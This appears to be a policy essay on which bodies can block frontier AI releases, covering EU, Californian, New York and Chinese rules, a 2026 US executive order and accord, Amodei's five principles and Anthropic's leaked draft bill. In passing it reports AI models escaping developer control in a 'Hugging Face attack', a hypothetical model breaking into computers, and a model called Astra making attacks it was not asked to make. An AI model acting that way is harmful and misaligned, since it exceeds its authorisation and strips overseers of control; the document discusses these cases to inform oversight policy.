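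The first breach would be the most informative test of the agreement. If evaluators found it within days, the company stopped, and the other members stayed in, the agreement would have survived the situation it was meant for. If the other members learned of the breach only through a leak months later, they would have good reason to wonder what else the evaluators had missed.

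## Who can stop a release?

When a company breaks a voluntary agreement, the other members can complain or leave, but only a government or a court could keep its model off the market. The law can give outsiders the right to be told about a model, to inspect it, to demand changes and to forbid its release or use.

Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes breaks into other people's computers. An agency with only a right to be notified will receive a report. If it can also inspect the model, it can run its own tests and learn how often this happens. If it can demand changes, it can make the company add a monitor, and if it can block the release, it can keep the model from the public until the monitor works.

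American states that regulate frontier models mostly have the power to require information from developers. Federal agencies can inspect a model when its developer invites them. The European Commission has all four powers, but it does not approve models before release. China's regulators also have all four powers over services offered to the public, and they can use them before launch.

### The main rules

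| Rule | Who is covered | What must exist before release | Who may block it | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Tests, a risk assessment, safeguards and security; companies that signed the code also send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the model | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
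| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and a transparency report | No agency | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Published safety information | No agency | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
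| China's interim measures for generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and a registered algorithm, if the service could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

The Commission's power to block a release is slightly indirect. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses, so the size of the fine matters. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe $600 million under the European rule, compared with $1 million in California, which is about 26 minutes of its revenue.

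China comes closest to having a check that can block a release. But its assessments focus on political and other prohibited content, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass them.

These rules cover training and internal use unevenly. Europe's code has companies assess risks while developing a model, but it is less clear what the AI Act requires for a prototype that nobody intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York also requires disclosure, but neither state requires developers to get permission to train or use a model. China's measures cover the data behind a public service but exempt research and internal use that never reach the public.

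Even the rules on reporting incidents have gaps. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain.

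Disclosure laws also let companies write the standard they will have to meet. A company that risks a fine for breaking its own published promises has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

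California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. A body could have made a release legally riskier by refusing a certificate, but it could not have prevented the release.

### Testing by invitation in Washington

Developers do not need a federal agency's approval to release a frontier model. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to help decide which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners.

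An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Both that draft and the final order ruled out approval of the kind the FDA gives American medicines, although some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The signed text does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release, but Congress could still create one.

The Commerce Department runs a second, older programme. Its testing centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may learn something new from this testing, but they can release a model even if they dislike the result.

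The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added promises about how companies supervise themselves. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Unlike a rule about release alone, the Accord covers training. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common auditor or testing method.

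The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". A monitor designed to detect the wrong danger could pass that audit, because the company decides what the monitor is intended to do.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same January date. In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in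 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Neither the Accord's dates nor the reporting instruction gave anyone a new legal power to hold back a model.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress create such a power. His five-part proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the five parts in detail.

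1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
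3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

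The wait would make little difference while each generation of models takes many months to build. But if a model could build its successor in three weeks, a company could go through about 17 generations in a year without a wait, four or five with a 60-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. The wait would give people some time to study each model before it was used to build the next.

But the wait limits only how often models can improve their successors, not how large each improvement is. Its wording could also leave a loophole. If "much more capable" meant 10% better on some measure, a company could make five improvements of 9% and end up with a model 54% better (1.09⁵) without waiting. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

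Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry that companies will comply only on paper, since filing the right report would not be a sufficient defense in court.

### The draft that leaked

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker text in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its provisions. The draft differs greatly from Anthropic's public positions, including the framework for legislation that the company published in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

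| Anthropic's position | What the government could block | On what grounds | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, June | Deployment | Catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or AI-accelerated AI development | The government |
| Draft bill, October | Release or use | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitioned it |
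| Amodei's principles, November | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or a threshold passed without matching safeguards | Regulators, under a clear procedure |

Under the October draft, it would have been hard to prove that a danger was "imminent". A model that could help design a virus might do no harm until someone had spent months in a laboratory, so its developer could argue that the danger was not imminent. Even after the Hugging Face attack, in which a model escaped its developer's control, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that damage above $1 billion was about to follow. The draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model.

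Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Stanciuc, Shakeel Hashim of Transformer found the draft weaker because it made a model much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That seems likely, because an evaluator known for failing models would struggle to find customers even if no single payment depended on a pass.

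The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That promise did not cover the strict conditions for blocking a model.

Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but does not believe Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said the October draft was the only federal bill the company had used its influence to back, and that the draft did none of the sensible things the essay proposes. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed a fair test, which is to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

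### Too weak, or too much power

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and argued that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The example of 17 generations partly supports him, because four or five generations a year would probably still be faster than today's pace. Amodei's pacing principle could slow progress further, but only if the agency set strict thresholds. Casar responded to the essay by repeating his call for a ban.

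Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, made the opposite objection. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, and that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials with power over it. He also expects established companies to write the rules and keep others out.

His point about officials is the stronger of the two. A government that can block any model could punish a company for its politics, or approve a dangerous model from a company it likes. Whether newcomers would be shut out depends on where the threshold is set. Anthropic's June framework would have covered only developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A small startup would be exempt, though one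 that grew past the threshold would face all the duties at once.

Requiring a judge's approval to block a model would protect companies from a biased official, but it could leave a dangerous model in use while lawyers argue. Congress could let an agency block a model for 30 days on its own authority, so that it could act in an emergency, but require it to convince a court before extending the block.

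### Could a regulator overrule a developer?

Amodei suggests that the Commerce Department's testing centre might set the thresholds. Formerly CAISI, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a technical specialist costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing. By comparison, Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

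CAISSI also lacks stable leadership and independence. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence. The arrangement also makes Le Pogam's worry more concrete, because a White House that wants to win a race with China might not welcome a finding that an American model is unsafe.

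Money alone would not be enough, because a power to block unsafe models also depends on people first agreeing how to test them. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, saying that it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

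Public bodies can still find things that developers miss. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed Astra making attacks it had not been asked to make, which OpenAI's tests with tempting targets had not revealed. The National Security Agency presumably knows more about hacking than CAISSI's budget would suggest, but its test for frontier models is classified, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Governments therefore have expertise, at least on cyberattacks, but in Britain and the United States the people who have it cannot forbid a release.

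How much expertise a regulator needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show that a model was about to cause a disaster, which might take a large staff and months of testing. If the developer had to show that the model was safe, a few good reviewers could reject its case after finding one serious flaw. A small agency could do that much sooner than it could build a complete case itself, though it would still need enough expertise to recognise such a flaw.

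### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several members are already preparing bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those changes would bring it closer to Amodei's principles than to his company's October draft.

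Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released an outline of another bill. Beyer co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write legislation. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

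A bill would still need Republican votes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Infocom reported that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. He could veto a bill that let regulators block models, and a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.
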